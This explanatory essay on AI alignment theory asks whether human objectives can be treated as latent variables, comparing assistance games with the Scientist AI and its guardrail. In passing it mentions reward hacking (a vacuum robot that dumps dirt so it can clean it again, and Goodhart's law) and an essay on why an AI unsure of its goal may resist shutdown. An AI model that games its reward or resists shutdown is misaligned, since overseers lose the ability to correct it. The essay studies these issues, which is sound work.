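# Whether human objectives are just another latent variable in a probabilistic world model

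## Background: two kinds of uncertainty in safe AI design

An AI system that works for people lacks information about the world, such as whether a drug cures a disease or whether a flight will leave on time, and about what those people want. AI safety researchers have built a family of designs around each kind of uncertainty. In assistance games, which Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley have worked on since 2016, a machine acts for people while uncertain about their objectives. The Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are developing at the Montreal non-profit LawZero, is uncertain about how the world works and reports probabilities.

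But people are part of the world, so a traveller's wish for a quick journey could be one more unobserved fact, like the state of the track. If so, the uncertainty in an assistance game is a special case of the uncertainty in the Scientist AI.

### Inferring what nobody saw

A householder looks out in the morning and sees wet grass. Did it rain overnight? Nobody was awake to see, so rain is here a latent variable: a quantity in a probabilistic model that nobody observes directly and that one infers from what one does observe. Before looking out, the householder gives rain some probability from the season and the forecast, say 30 per cent. That is the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Suppose the grass is wet after nine rainy nights in ten, and also after two dry nights in ten, because a neighbour sometimes runs a sprinkler. Bayes' rule combines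 prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probabilities that the model assigns to its hypotheses after taking the evidence into account:

$$P(\text{rain}\mid\text{wet}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.66$$

The wet grass has raised the probability of rain from 30 to about 66 per cent. In a desert, with a prior of 1 per cent, the same evidence would raise it only to about 4 per cent. If the householder then learns that the sprinkler ran, the probability of rain drops again, because the sprinkler already explains the water. Similarly, an act that seems to show what someone wants is weaker evidence once we find another explanation for it.

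*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses wet grass to explain why reasoning from effects back to causes is hard. It is easy to estimate how likely grass is to be wet if it rained, but estimating how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet requires weighing snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other way grass can get wet. In the design the paper proposes, each hypothesis is a whole theory of the world. A theory's prior falls exponentially with the length of its description, so of two theories that fit the data equally well, the shorter gets far more weight. The system averages the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, for the sake of safety. When two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action does harm, a system that commits to a single explanation may estimate no risk,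 while a system that averages estimates a substantial one.

### World models, rewards and hidden states

A world model, in the broad sense that matters for the reduction, is a probabilistic model of how observations arise, including people's behaviour. Other definitions focus more on use. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes world models as predicting the consequences of actions, which makes them useful for planning and control. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) says a world model should describe the dynamics of the system's environment, and lists it as one of three components. The other two are a safety specification, which states a property the system must have, and a verifier, which checks that the system has it according to the model. This framework separates the model of what will happen from the statement of what should happen, and somebody has to supply both.

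Designers usually use a reward function to specify what should happen. It gives each possible course of events a number, with higher numbers for better ones. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares designing a reward function to designing the scoring function of a game, and warns that it can be very difficult. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. A perfect world model would not have prevented this, because the robot would have predicted the dumping accurately and still chosen it for the reward.

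A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, puts these pieces together. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a standard treatment in AI, using techniques from operations research. The world is in some state, part of which the decision-maker cannot see. Each action brings a reward and a new observation, and changes the state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action (this is the "Markov" part). The decision-maker keeps a posterior over the hidden state, updates it after every observation, and picks actions to maximize expected total reward. A doctor who orders a blood test before prescribing faces a problem of this kind, since the test does not treat the patient but its result helps the doctor choose a better prescription.

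### The assistance game and the Scientist AI

In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this setting as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. At the start, a state of the world and a parameter θ, which determines the reward function, are drawn at random. The human sees θ, while the robot has only a prior over its possible values. At each step, both see the current state, act, and observe each other's action. Because they share the same reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should come to help with the coffee without wanting any itself. The robot needs to keep track of only the current state and its posterior over θ.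 To update that posterior, it needs a likelihood, which has to come from an assumption about how a human with a given objective behaves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit that the update depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done in other circumstances, as well as on the observed action. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that if people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly, machines must pursue those objectives while remaining uncertain what they are.

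The Scientist AI has no θ to serve. Its core is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the Predictor to approximate a posterior given a fixed dataset. Most text enters that dataset as a communication act, which records that someone said something separately from whether it is true. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers, so it should be able to forecast what agents will do, including deceptive ones, without preferring any outcome. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes this principle as separating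 understanding from preferences about how the world unfolds. A scaffold of ordinary code around the Predictor makes the decisions, and it withholds an answer when the predicted risk of releasing it is too far above the risk of staying silent. Under assumptions about the training process, Bengio and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor. They add that the guarantee does not rule out using the Predictor as part of a system that pursues goals.

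Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a working assistant for the game Minecraft in *AssistanceZero*. Here θ is the house that the human has in mind, one of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty. With the assistant, a simulated builder needed about 158 actions of placing and breaking blocks, down from about 200 when working alone, and more of the house was completed. Human players also needed fewer actions with its help. When the assistant built the walls too high and the human knocked out one block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. This is good evidence that a machine can act well on a posterior over goals, at least where a goal is a grid of blocks that the human can look at. The Scientist AI is at an earlier stage. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the step that turns raw text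 into communication acts and factual statements, but not yet a finished algorithm.

### One kind of uncertainty or two

Some wording in both literatures already blurs the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. The prior in an assistance game covers pairs of a world state and a value of θ. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues use the hidden state to represent private information about the human's preferences or objectives, but their abstract describes what the human observes as "a latent state of the world". In the other literature, Bengio and colleagues call in their 2025 Scientist AI paper for a system that stays uncertain about "how the world works, including human intentions", and they credit the general approach to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, among others.

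Calling human objectives a latent variable settles little, since a modeller can include any unknown in the hidden state. The modeller also has to decide how to represent the human. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues treats the human as part of the environment, with a goal that the machine cannot see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deliberately depart from this and make the human a second decision-maker, because a human modelled as part of the environment has no incentive to teach the machine.

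If people are part of the modelled world, is uncertainty about their objectives ordinary uncertainty about the world, to be handled with priors, likelihoods and posteriors just like uncertainty about rain? If it is, do the two designs differ in any way other than that an assistance-game machine acts on its posterior while a Predictor reports one?

A "yes" to the first part can mean three different things. It can mean that there is a fact about what a given person wants, whether or not anyone finds it out. It can mean that an observer with the right data could infer that fact. Or it can mean that a system should be steered by what people want. The first does not guarantee the second, since a man who died in 1850 and left no letters presumably had wishes about his burial that no one can now infer. Nor does inferring what someone wants mean that one should act on it. A detective may work out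 exactly what a blackmailer wants, but nobody concludes that the detective should help him get it. The Predictor is meant to work like the detective. LawZero notes that it can estimate whether an action is likely to violate a moral principle without caring about the principle.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws much the same distinctions when it objects to treating preferences as "ontologically, epistemologically, or normatively basic". It proposes aligning AI systems with normative standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of an assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. Someone could accept that proposal and still agree that preferences are facts and that a good model can infer many of them.

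Probability theory helps least with the step from describing the world to steering it. *The problem of fully updated deference*, an essay on why an AI that is unsure of its goal may still resist shutdown, says the central difficulty is finding a function that takes a purely physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value. A very capable system would be good at producing the description, but not necessarily the function. According to the essay, no formal proposal for such a function had survived criticism as of 2017.

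### Maya's next trip

A small example shows where the disagreements lie. Maya travels for work to a city she can reach by plane or train. The plane is faster, but the train has lower emissions. She took the train last time, and an assistant must now book her next trip.

Maya's train ride most obviously suggests that she cares about low emissions, but she may instead care about speed and have believed, last time, that a strike had grounded flights. This second explanation holds even if the strike was only a false rumour. Her objective and her belief are therefore two latent variables, with four possible combinations. If she cared about speed and had heard of no strike, she would probably have flown, so the train ride is evidence against that combination. In the other three, she would take the train. Like the sprinkler, the strike is an alternative explanation, so the more likely it is that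 she had heard of one, the weaker the evidence from her train ride that she cares about emissions.

How much less depends on the prior and on the choice model, which is an assumption about how a person's objective and beliefs lead to their actions. Maya might have taken the train for the view, or because her employer booked it, and inferences from one ticket will be too confident if the model omits these possibilities. A machine in an assistance game would use its posterior to book a seat, or would ask her first if the answer were worth interrupting her. A Predictor would return a probability that Maya prefers lower emissions to a shorter trip, and leave the booking to someone else.

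There are three competing views of what that probability is about. The first is that wants are hidden facts about the world, just as whether it rained last night is, so a good enough world model would also cover Maya's concern for speed or emissions. The second accepts these facts but holds that they give the assistant no objective until someone supplies a bridge principle, a rule stating which facts about people determine the objective a system should serve. Armstrong and colleagues write this rule as a separate probability distribution over reward functions given environments. The third is that there is often nothing fixed to infer, because Maya may settle what she prefers only while answering the question. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the general point that being unsure which utility function someone has differs from being unsure whether the person has one.

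## The case that preferences are hidden facts about the world

What people want is one of the causes of what they do. If Maya took the train because she cares about emissions, a model that leaves out that concern will predict her bookings worse. The model can infer the concern from her bookings, much as a physician infers an infection from a fever. On this view, uncertainty about what someone wants is the same kind of uncertainty as uncertainty about any other hidden fact.

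### Inferring a want and a belief together

Maya's train ride is a good first test, with both her objective and her belief about the strike hidden. Suppose that before seeing any booking, the assistant gives probability 0.5 to each objective, low emissions or speed. It also gives probability 0.2 to her believing that a strike has grounded flights, whatever her objective. In the choice model, if she wants low emissions, she takes the train with probability 0.9 whether or not she believes there is a strike. If she wants speed, she takes it with probability 0.9 if she believes there is a strike and 0.1 if she doesn't.

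| Maya wants | Believed in a strike | Prior | Chance of taking the train | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | Yes | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.155 |
| Low emissions | No | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.621 |
| Speed | Yes | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.155 |
| Speed | No | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.069 |

The products add up to 0.58, the overall probability that she takes the train. Dividing each product by 0.58 gives the last column, and adding up the relevant rows gives

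$$P(\text{low emissions}\mid\text{train}) = \frac{0.45}{0.58} \approx 0.776, \qquad P(\text{strike belief}\mid\text{train}) = \frac{0.18}{0.58} \approx 0.31.$$

One application of Bayes' rule has raised the probabilities of both the want and the belief, from 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, and made them dependent on each other. If the assistant now finds an old message in which Maya mentions the strike, the probability that she wants low emissions drops back to 0.5, since she would have taken the train either way. If it learns that she had heard of no strike, that probability rises to 0.9. The arithmetic does not mark one column as a value and the other as a fact. In this example, wanting low emissions and believing in a strike each raise the chance of the train from 0.1 to 0.9, so the two differ only in their priors.

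Psychologists have found that people reason about each other in roughly this way. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* describes a model by Baker and colleagues in which an agent updates its beliefs from what it perceives, then acts efficiently to get what it desires. Running the model backwards from observed actions yields the agent's beliefs and desires together. The model predicts human judgments well, at least in settings with few possible beliefs and desires. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, similar models can closely match observers' inferences about preferences, costs, habits and even intelligence. This is evidence about how people attribute wants to each other, which is weaker than evidence that the attributions are correct.

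Work on medical decisions comes closer to the second kind of evidence. Decision theory traditionally assumes that a person's utility function is known. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska, 2013) proposes treating the utility a person attaches to an outcome as a random variable, like any other attribute of that person. One can then learn its distribution from a database of people who each answered some questions about their utilities. Chajewska assumes that the population falls into statistically coherent groups, and tests the method on synthetic data and on real utilities from prenatal diagnosis. With the learned distribution, robust estimates of a person's utilities need significantly fewer questions. Data on other patients therefore help predict what a new patient wants, as they would for an attribute like blood pressure.

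Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats choosing which questions to ask as planning with a partly hidden state, where each question takes effort and some answers improve the eventual decision much more than others. Maya's assistant faces a small version of this problem. If the right booking is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, booking the train based on the posterior is worth 0.776 on average. Asking first is worth 1 minus the burden of the interruption, so the assistant should ask whenever that burden is below 0.224.

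### The assistance game written out

The assistance game extends this calculation to many steps, with both parties acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a tuple, that is, a list of everything one has to specify:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | States of the world, visible to both players | Timetables, fares, seats left |
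| $A^H, A^R$ | Actions open to the human and to the machine | Maya books or replies; the assistant books, asks or waits |
| $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$ | Probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The last cheap seat sells |
| $\Theta$ | Possible reward parameters; only the human sees the actual one, θ | Low emissions, or speed |
| $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ | The reward that both players share | How good a trip is for Maya, given what she wants |
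| $P_0(s,\theta)$ | Prior over the starting state and θ | The 0.5 for each objective |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor between 0 and 1, the weight on later rewards | How much next year's trips count today |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Both the human's and the machine's policies can use everything that has happened so far, but only the human's can also use θ. A pair of policies is optimal if it maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the prior.

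The machine is given the function $R$, so it can compute how good each trip would be for someone who wants low emissions or for someone who wants speed. It doesn't have the value of θ. The game therefore replaces an unknown reward function with a known function that has one unknown argument, and the reduction depends on this step.

### Folding the human into the environment

Suppose next that the human follows a fixed policy $\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$, which gives the probability of each human action in each state for each possible objective. The human is then just another part of the environment with known statistical behaviour. Put θ into the state, so that the full state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, of which the machine sees only $s$. Treat the human's actions as observations. In the notation of the game, the dynamics that Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized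 Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write down for this case are

$$P\big((s',\theta'),a^H \mid (s,\theta),a^R\big) = T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\theta'=\theta]\cdot \pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta).$$

The first factor on the right describes how the world changes. The second is 1 if θ stays the same and 0 otherwise, so the objective never changes during the game. The third is the choice model. Together with the reward, these dynamics define a POMDP with one decision-maker, the machine. Its belief $b(\theta)$ changes after each human action according to

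$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\vartheta\in\Theta}\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\vartheta)\,b(\vartheta)}.$$

The transition probability $T$ cancels because it is the same for every θ, so all the evidence about the objective comes from the human's behaviour. The modeller handles Maya's strike rumour by adding her belief to the hidden state alongside θ, and the same update gives the table above.

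The idea is older than the name "assistance game". In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) use the term "hidden-goal MDP" for a Markov decision process in which only the user's goal is hidden from the assistant. In one of their examples, a person crosses a grid of rooms to fetch something and has to open a door before each step. The assistant can open doors ahead of the person but does not know what the person is fetching. If it did, it would face an ordinary planning problem. A hidden-goal problem is therefore a collection of ordinary problems, one per goal, and the assistant does not know which one it is in. The human's policy is part of the problem's definition and does not have to be optimal in any sense.

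Under some extra conditions, Fern and Tadepalli prove how quickly an assistant can narrow down a person's goal. At each step the assistant offers to help with one action, and the person accepts if that action suits the goal. To choose the action, the assistant adds up the probabilities of the remaining goals that each action would suit, and offers the one with the highest total. Each time the person declines, the assistant can rule out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the person will decline at most ten times.

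*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) shows that hidden-goal problems are, in the worst case, as hard as POMDPs in general, even though only the goal is hidden and it never changes. This holds even if the world itself has no randomness, because one can move the randomness of any POMDP into the human's behaviour. An assistance problem with a fixed human policy is a problem about a hidden state, and any problem about a hidden state can also be rewritten as one about a hidden goal. Fern and colleagues call the rewritten problems pathological, since the human's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Still, the mathematics does not distinguish uncertainty about goals from uncertainty about anything else.

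Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for recovering a reward function from someone's behaviour, can be read the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that many of its algorithms amount to estimating a hidden state that includes θ, each under a different assumption about the human's policy. Shah and colleagues proved the general result in 2020. As Laidlaw and colleagues summarize it, once the human's policy is fixed, finding the machine's best response is the same problem as solving a POMDP with one decision-maker.

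An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows the whole procedure. A human can make two items of stationery, after which a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The reward for $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$, and the prior on θ is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the human's policy is to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if θ is above 2/3. The robot sees two staples, so its posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with mean 1/6. Because it will get no more evidence, its best action is the one with the highest reward at that mean. At θ = 1/6, 90 staples are worth 75, the mixed batch 50, and 90 paperclips 15, so the robot makes staples.

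Now suppose the human makes whatever is worth most at the moment and ignores the robot. If the human makes two staples, the robot can infer only that θ is below 1/2, with a mean of 1/4. The same observation should lead the robot to a different conclusion because the human's policy is different. The robot makes staples in both cases here, but assuming the wrong policy will sometimes lead it to the wrong action, so the reduction works only if the robot has the right model of the human's policy.

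### When the human responds to the machine

A human who knows that a machine is watching may not follow a fixed policy. Malik and colleagues give the example of a human and a robot cooking together. The human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and at each step each prepares one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or nothing. If the human chooses by looking only at the recipe and at what is already prepared, the robot faces a POMDP. But a human who wants soup may also consider what the robot will infer, and start with tomatoes because only the soup needs them. The human's policy and the robot's plan then depend on each other. Nobody can write down the dynamics in advance, so the problem does not reduce to a single-agent POMDP.

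The full game is a decentralized POMDP, a problem in which several decision-makers share a reward but each acts on private information. In general, known algorithms for such problems can take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get around this by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The human applies the rule to the actual θ. Since the coordinator wrote the rule, it can infer from the human's action which values of θ remain possible.

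The coordinator is a single decision-maker facing a partly hidden state, so its problem is also a POMDP. This POMDP has $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states, one for each pair of world state and reward parameter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. The robot therefore needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ, even in the joint problem.

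Planning takes a lot of computation because the coordinator has to choose among $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A^R|$ combinations at each step. In the kitchen, with four actions each, that makes 64 combinations for two recipes and more than four million for ten. Malik and colleagues avoid most of this computation by using the fact that the human has full information. The robot's response to each human action is known during planning, so the algorithm can compute the human's best action for each θ directly and search only over the robot's four actions. Their method also works when the human isn't perfectly rational, as long as a known rule links the human's action probabilities to how good each action is. In one standard rule, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the action's expected long-run value and a higher β means fewer mistakes.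 *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes planning over beliefs as too slow for a robot to do while helping someone, even with such speedups, and solves the game exactly for cases in which one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty.

The coordinator argument depends on designers being able to program both players to follow the agreed policies, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. If two arrangements are equally good, a real person might follow one while the machine assumes the other, and the machine would then misread what the person does. The theorem describes the best that two perfectly coordinated players could achieve, but an assistant can't use it to determine which policy Maya follows.

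A defender of the hidden-facts view can reasonably reply that Maya's policy is also a fact about the world, so the modeller can put a prior on it too. Fern and colleagues give their assistant a prior that favours user policies closer to optimal, and the assistant updates it while watching the user work. Assistants built this way substantially reduced people's effort in two game-like environments and in finding folders on a computer. A person who reacts to the machine is harder to predict than one who does not, but the person's objective is still a hidden part of the state. The reaction changes the likelihood of the person's behaviour given that objective. The world model must therefore include the machine itself, because people's behaviour depends on what they expect the machine to do.

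The reduction takes even more computation when the human, too, sees only part of the world, as Maya did when she heard the strike rumour. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study games in which both players may have private observations of the world and only the human knows θ. These games are as general as decentralized POMDPs with two players, and just as hard. A coordinator could still plan for both players, but its hidden state would have to include everything that each had privately observed. One result in the paper reverses the roles in the single-agent reduction, so that an assistant with a fixed policy known to the human becomes part of the human's environment. The human can then calculate correct probabilities for the state of the world, even when the assistant sometimes withholds information.

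### Goals that change, and goals nobody listed

In the original game, θ is a single fixed value drawn from a set the designer specifies in advance. Two recent formulations relax these assumptions but still treat the objective as a hidden state.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, ICML 2026) lets the human's objective, θ, differ from round to round. In each round, only the human observes θ. The human acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward that the assistant can see. Because the assistant doesn't know θ, it can't work out what its other options would have earned. The sequence of objectives may follow any pattern but must be fixed before play starts, so the assistant can't influence what the human will want later. This suits the hidden-facts view well, because what Maya will want in March is then like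 the weather in March, which the assistant doesn't know and can't change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist if objectives may depend on earlier rounds.

Their main result is that efficient algorithms for the human and the assistant can earn, on average over many rounds, at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best pair of fixed policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The proof treats the assistant's policy as a list of offers of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Each additional offer helps less as the list grows, and efficient methods are known to achieve at least about 63 per cent of the best possible value on problems with that structure.

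For each human action, the assistant in this scheme records which responses have been rewarded. It needs only its own options and the rewards it has observed, and it never computes a posterior over θ. A machine can therefore serve a hidden objective without inferring it. But this works only because this assistant observes the reward, whereas the one in the original game must rely on the human's behaviour.

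The other formulation drops the list of possible goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces open-universe assistance games. In its example, a user asks a grocery-shopping assistant for cake ingredients, then wants a vanilla cake for twelve, then adds that it must contain no dairy. No designer could have listed all such goals in advance. The game's state therefore combines the state of the world with a set of goals, $(s_t, \{\theta_t^i\})$, and the set can grow, shrink or change at each step. The transition function also covers these changes, and the reward is the number of active goals the assistant has satisfied.

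Ma and colleagues took this construction from open-universe POMDPs, which other researchers had developed for worlds with an unknown number of objects, such as a shop whose stock the assistant cannot list in advance. The same method works when the assistant does not know which goals the customer has, which directly demonstrates that the two kinds of uncertainty have the same form.

Exact inference over an open-ended set of goals is intractable, so Ma and colleagues use language models to propose candidate goals from the conversation, discard unlikely ones and rank the rest. They tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer was guaranteed to be among the candidates, comparing candidates in pairs found it every time, while asking a model for the most likely candidate, or for probabilities, found it 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When the language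 model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a model that answered the question directly. A posterior over goals cannot identify the right goal if that goal is missing from the candidates. A defender of the hidden-facts view can accept this, since a doctor also cannot diagnose a disease they have never heard of.

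## How world-model designs represent what people want

The Scientist AI can represent a person's goal even if no designer listed it in advance. Bengio and colleagues (2026) assign a true-or-false variable to every statement, in ordinary language, mathematics or code, that describes a definite property of the world. "Maya wants low emissions" and "A strike has grounded flights" are both such statements, so goals and other facts belong to the same model, consistent with the hidden-facts view. A goal can still be left out in practice, because for each question a component called the Explainer picks only a small set of unobserved statements for the Predictor to consider. Unlike the assistance game, this design does not use people's goals to direct the system's behavior.

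### Uncertainty about intentions

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues counted human intentions as part of how the world works while discussing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it. Let A be what people want, which is hard to write down, and B a formula that approximates it. Raising B at first raises A too, but past some point A falls while B keeps rising. A more capable optimizer can push B further past that point. Their example, which they call apocryphal, is a nail factory that produced masses of tiny useless nails when its quota was based on number, and huge useless ones when the quota switched to weight.

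As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues propose that the system act cautiously when it is uncertain, including about intentions, so that it never strays far from what A would recommend. This makes A an unknown with a posterior, much like θ in an assistance game. But they give the proposal only a few sentences and don't specify a set of possible objectives or a choice model. They regard intentions as facts about the world but don't explain in this passage how a system would infer them.

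### A rule with several readings

A guardrail applies this caution by checking actions that another AI proposes. In the 2025 paper, the guardrail first generates a distribution over plausible readings of a safety rule or moral instruction. It then estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of those readings, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

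Suppose a booking agent proposes a night train for Maya, whose employer has the rule "Never book travel that harms the traveller". On a narrow reading, which has probability 0.8, harm means injury or financial loss, and the night train has a 1 per cent chance of causing it. On a broad reading, which has probability 0.2, harm also includes a sleepless night before a day of meetings, and the chance is 60 per cent. Anything that violates the narrow reading also violates the broad one, so the chance of violating at least one is 60 per cent. The guardrail's threshold is 30 per cent, so it blocks the booking. If it averaged over the two readings instead, the risk would be 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 12.8 per cent, and it would allow the booking.

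The 2026 version is closer to averaging. A designer names a harmful event H in ordinary language, and uncertainty about what H means becomes part of the Predictor's uncertainty about whether H will happen. The guardrail then computes

$$\Delta = \max\big(0,\ \operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid\text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\big), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

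where $Q$ is the Predictor's probability, and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold. For a booking, the comparison would be with a safe default, such as booking nothing. If booking nothing carries a 2 per cent chance of harm, the night train multiplies the odds of harm by about seven, which makes Δ about 2. The broad reading now counts only in proportion to its probability of 0.2.

That 0.2 could be the probability that the employer had the broad reading in mind. If so, it concerns a person's intention, a hidden fact of the same kind as Maya's concern for emissions. But the 2025 guardrail also handles moral instructions, where the question may be what ought to count as harm, and nobody's intention settles that. Blocking whatever violates any plausible reading partly avoids this problem, because the guardrail then has to determine only which readings are plausible, not which is right.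 However, it will block more harmless actions as it admits more readings.

### What somebody said, and whether it is true

Most of what a Predictor could learn about anyone's wants comes from text. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that the training data contains no ground truth about "what people actually want". It usually contains only records of what people said, which often contradict each other.

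A preprocessing step called contextualization rewrites the training text. It marks a record as a factual observation only if the record contains a direct measurement, the output of a program that has actually run, or a proven statement. By default, it labels everything else as a communication act, with its source, venue and date. "Someone wrote X" is true even if the writer was lying, so the Predictor can safely learn from it.

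Whether X itself is true becomes a latent variable. When a communication act contains a claim, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include the claim's truth among the possible explanations of why someone made it. The 2025 paper mentions the author's intentions as one competing explanation. If a colleague of Maya's writes that a strike has grounded all flights, the claim may be true, the colleague may have misread a headline, or the colleague may want to get out of a trip. Intentions thus enter the model as causes of what people write, just as they entered the assistance game as causes of what people do.

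Maya's own words are evidence in the same way. After her train ride, the probability that she wants low emissions is 0.776. Suppose she then writes in a staff survey that she wants low emissions. She would write this with probability 0.95 if it were true, and with probability 0.5 if she really wanted speed, because her company praises green travellers. Her answer raises the probability that she wants low emissions to about 0.87. In an anonymous survey, someone who wanted speed might give that answer with a probability of only 0.05, and the same answer would then raise the probability from 0.776 to about 0.99.

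A real Predictor would only approximate this calculation. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable and say that one can generally only infer their probability, so nobody could check the Predictor's answer against the data. Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that the variable named "Maya wants low emissions" comes to represent whether she does.

### A fact, a taste and a moral judgement

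Bengio and colleagues use the example of a factual claim from the Flat Earth Society's 2025 list of frequently asked questions, that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². Contextualization records that the society stated this. The claim itself becomes a latent hypothesis, which should get a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

Repeating the claim doesn't necessarily make it more probable. If members of the society would post it with probability 0.9 whether or not it were true, then by Bayes' rule a post doesn't change the claim's probability. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat the claim, while one trained on contextualized text would learn more about the people who make it.

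Bengio and colleagues represent a preference as a fact about the person who holds it. They treat "Red is the best color" as the expression of a preference, even though it is phrased as a factual claim. It is therefore not a valid statement, and the model has no variable for whether it is true. The dataset instead records "Yoshua Bengio said 'Red is the best color'". The Explainer can then propose a valid statement, "Yoshua prefers the color red over others", as the reason he said so.

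It is harder to say whether there is a further fact about "torture is wrong". Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements are neither true nor false, while other philosophers hold that they are true or false like any other claim. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that contextualization has to take a side. They reply that everyone can agree that "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is either true or false, whatever they think about torture or moral truth. They do not promise convergence to the moral truth to those who believe that moral claims also have definite truth values, and they note that human scientists have no such guarantee either. Their argument for the Predictor's accuracy covers only claims with a definite truth value.

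This reply settles how to store the sentence, but not what to infer from it. The Explainer must consider the truth of every claim it encounters, so the designers have to decide whether "torture is wrong" makes a claim. If it does, the model needs a variable for whether torture is wrong. If it works like the sentence about red, the model needs only a variable for whether the speaker disapproves of torture.

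Even with a variable for wrongness, the Predictor might learn nothing about it from the data. Suppose that sympathy, upbringing and the fear of being tortured explain why people condemn torture equally well whether or not torture is wrong. Then millions of condemnations would leave the probability that torture is wrong at its prior value, as the flat-Earth posts did. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts, can object that people condemn torture partly because they have recognized that it is wrong. But the Predictor could learn from their condemnations only if its prior gave some weight to theories in which moral facts influence what people believe, so whoever chooses the prior has to decide whether to include such theories.

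### What Maya wants and what matters

A few sentences about Maya's trip show where the line falls.

| Sentence | Place in a Scientist AI |
|---|---|
| Maya wrote, "I want low emissions." | Observed communication act |
| Maya wants low emissions. | Latent fact about Maya, with a probability |
| Low emissions are what matters. | Possibly no fact at all, and no guarantee of finding it if there is one |
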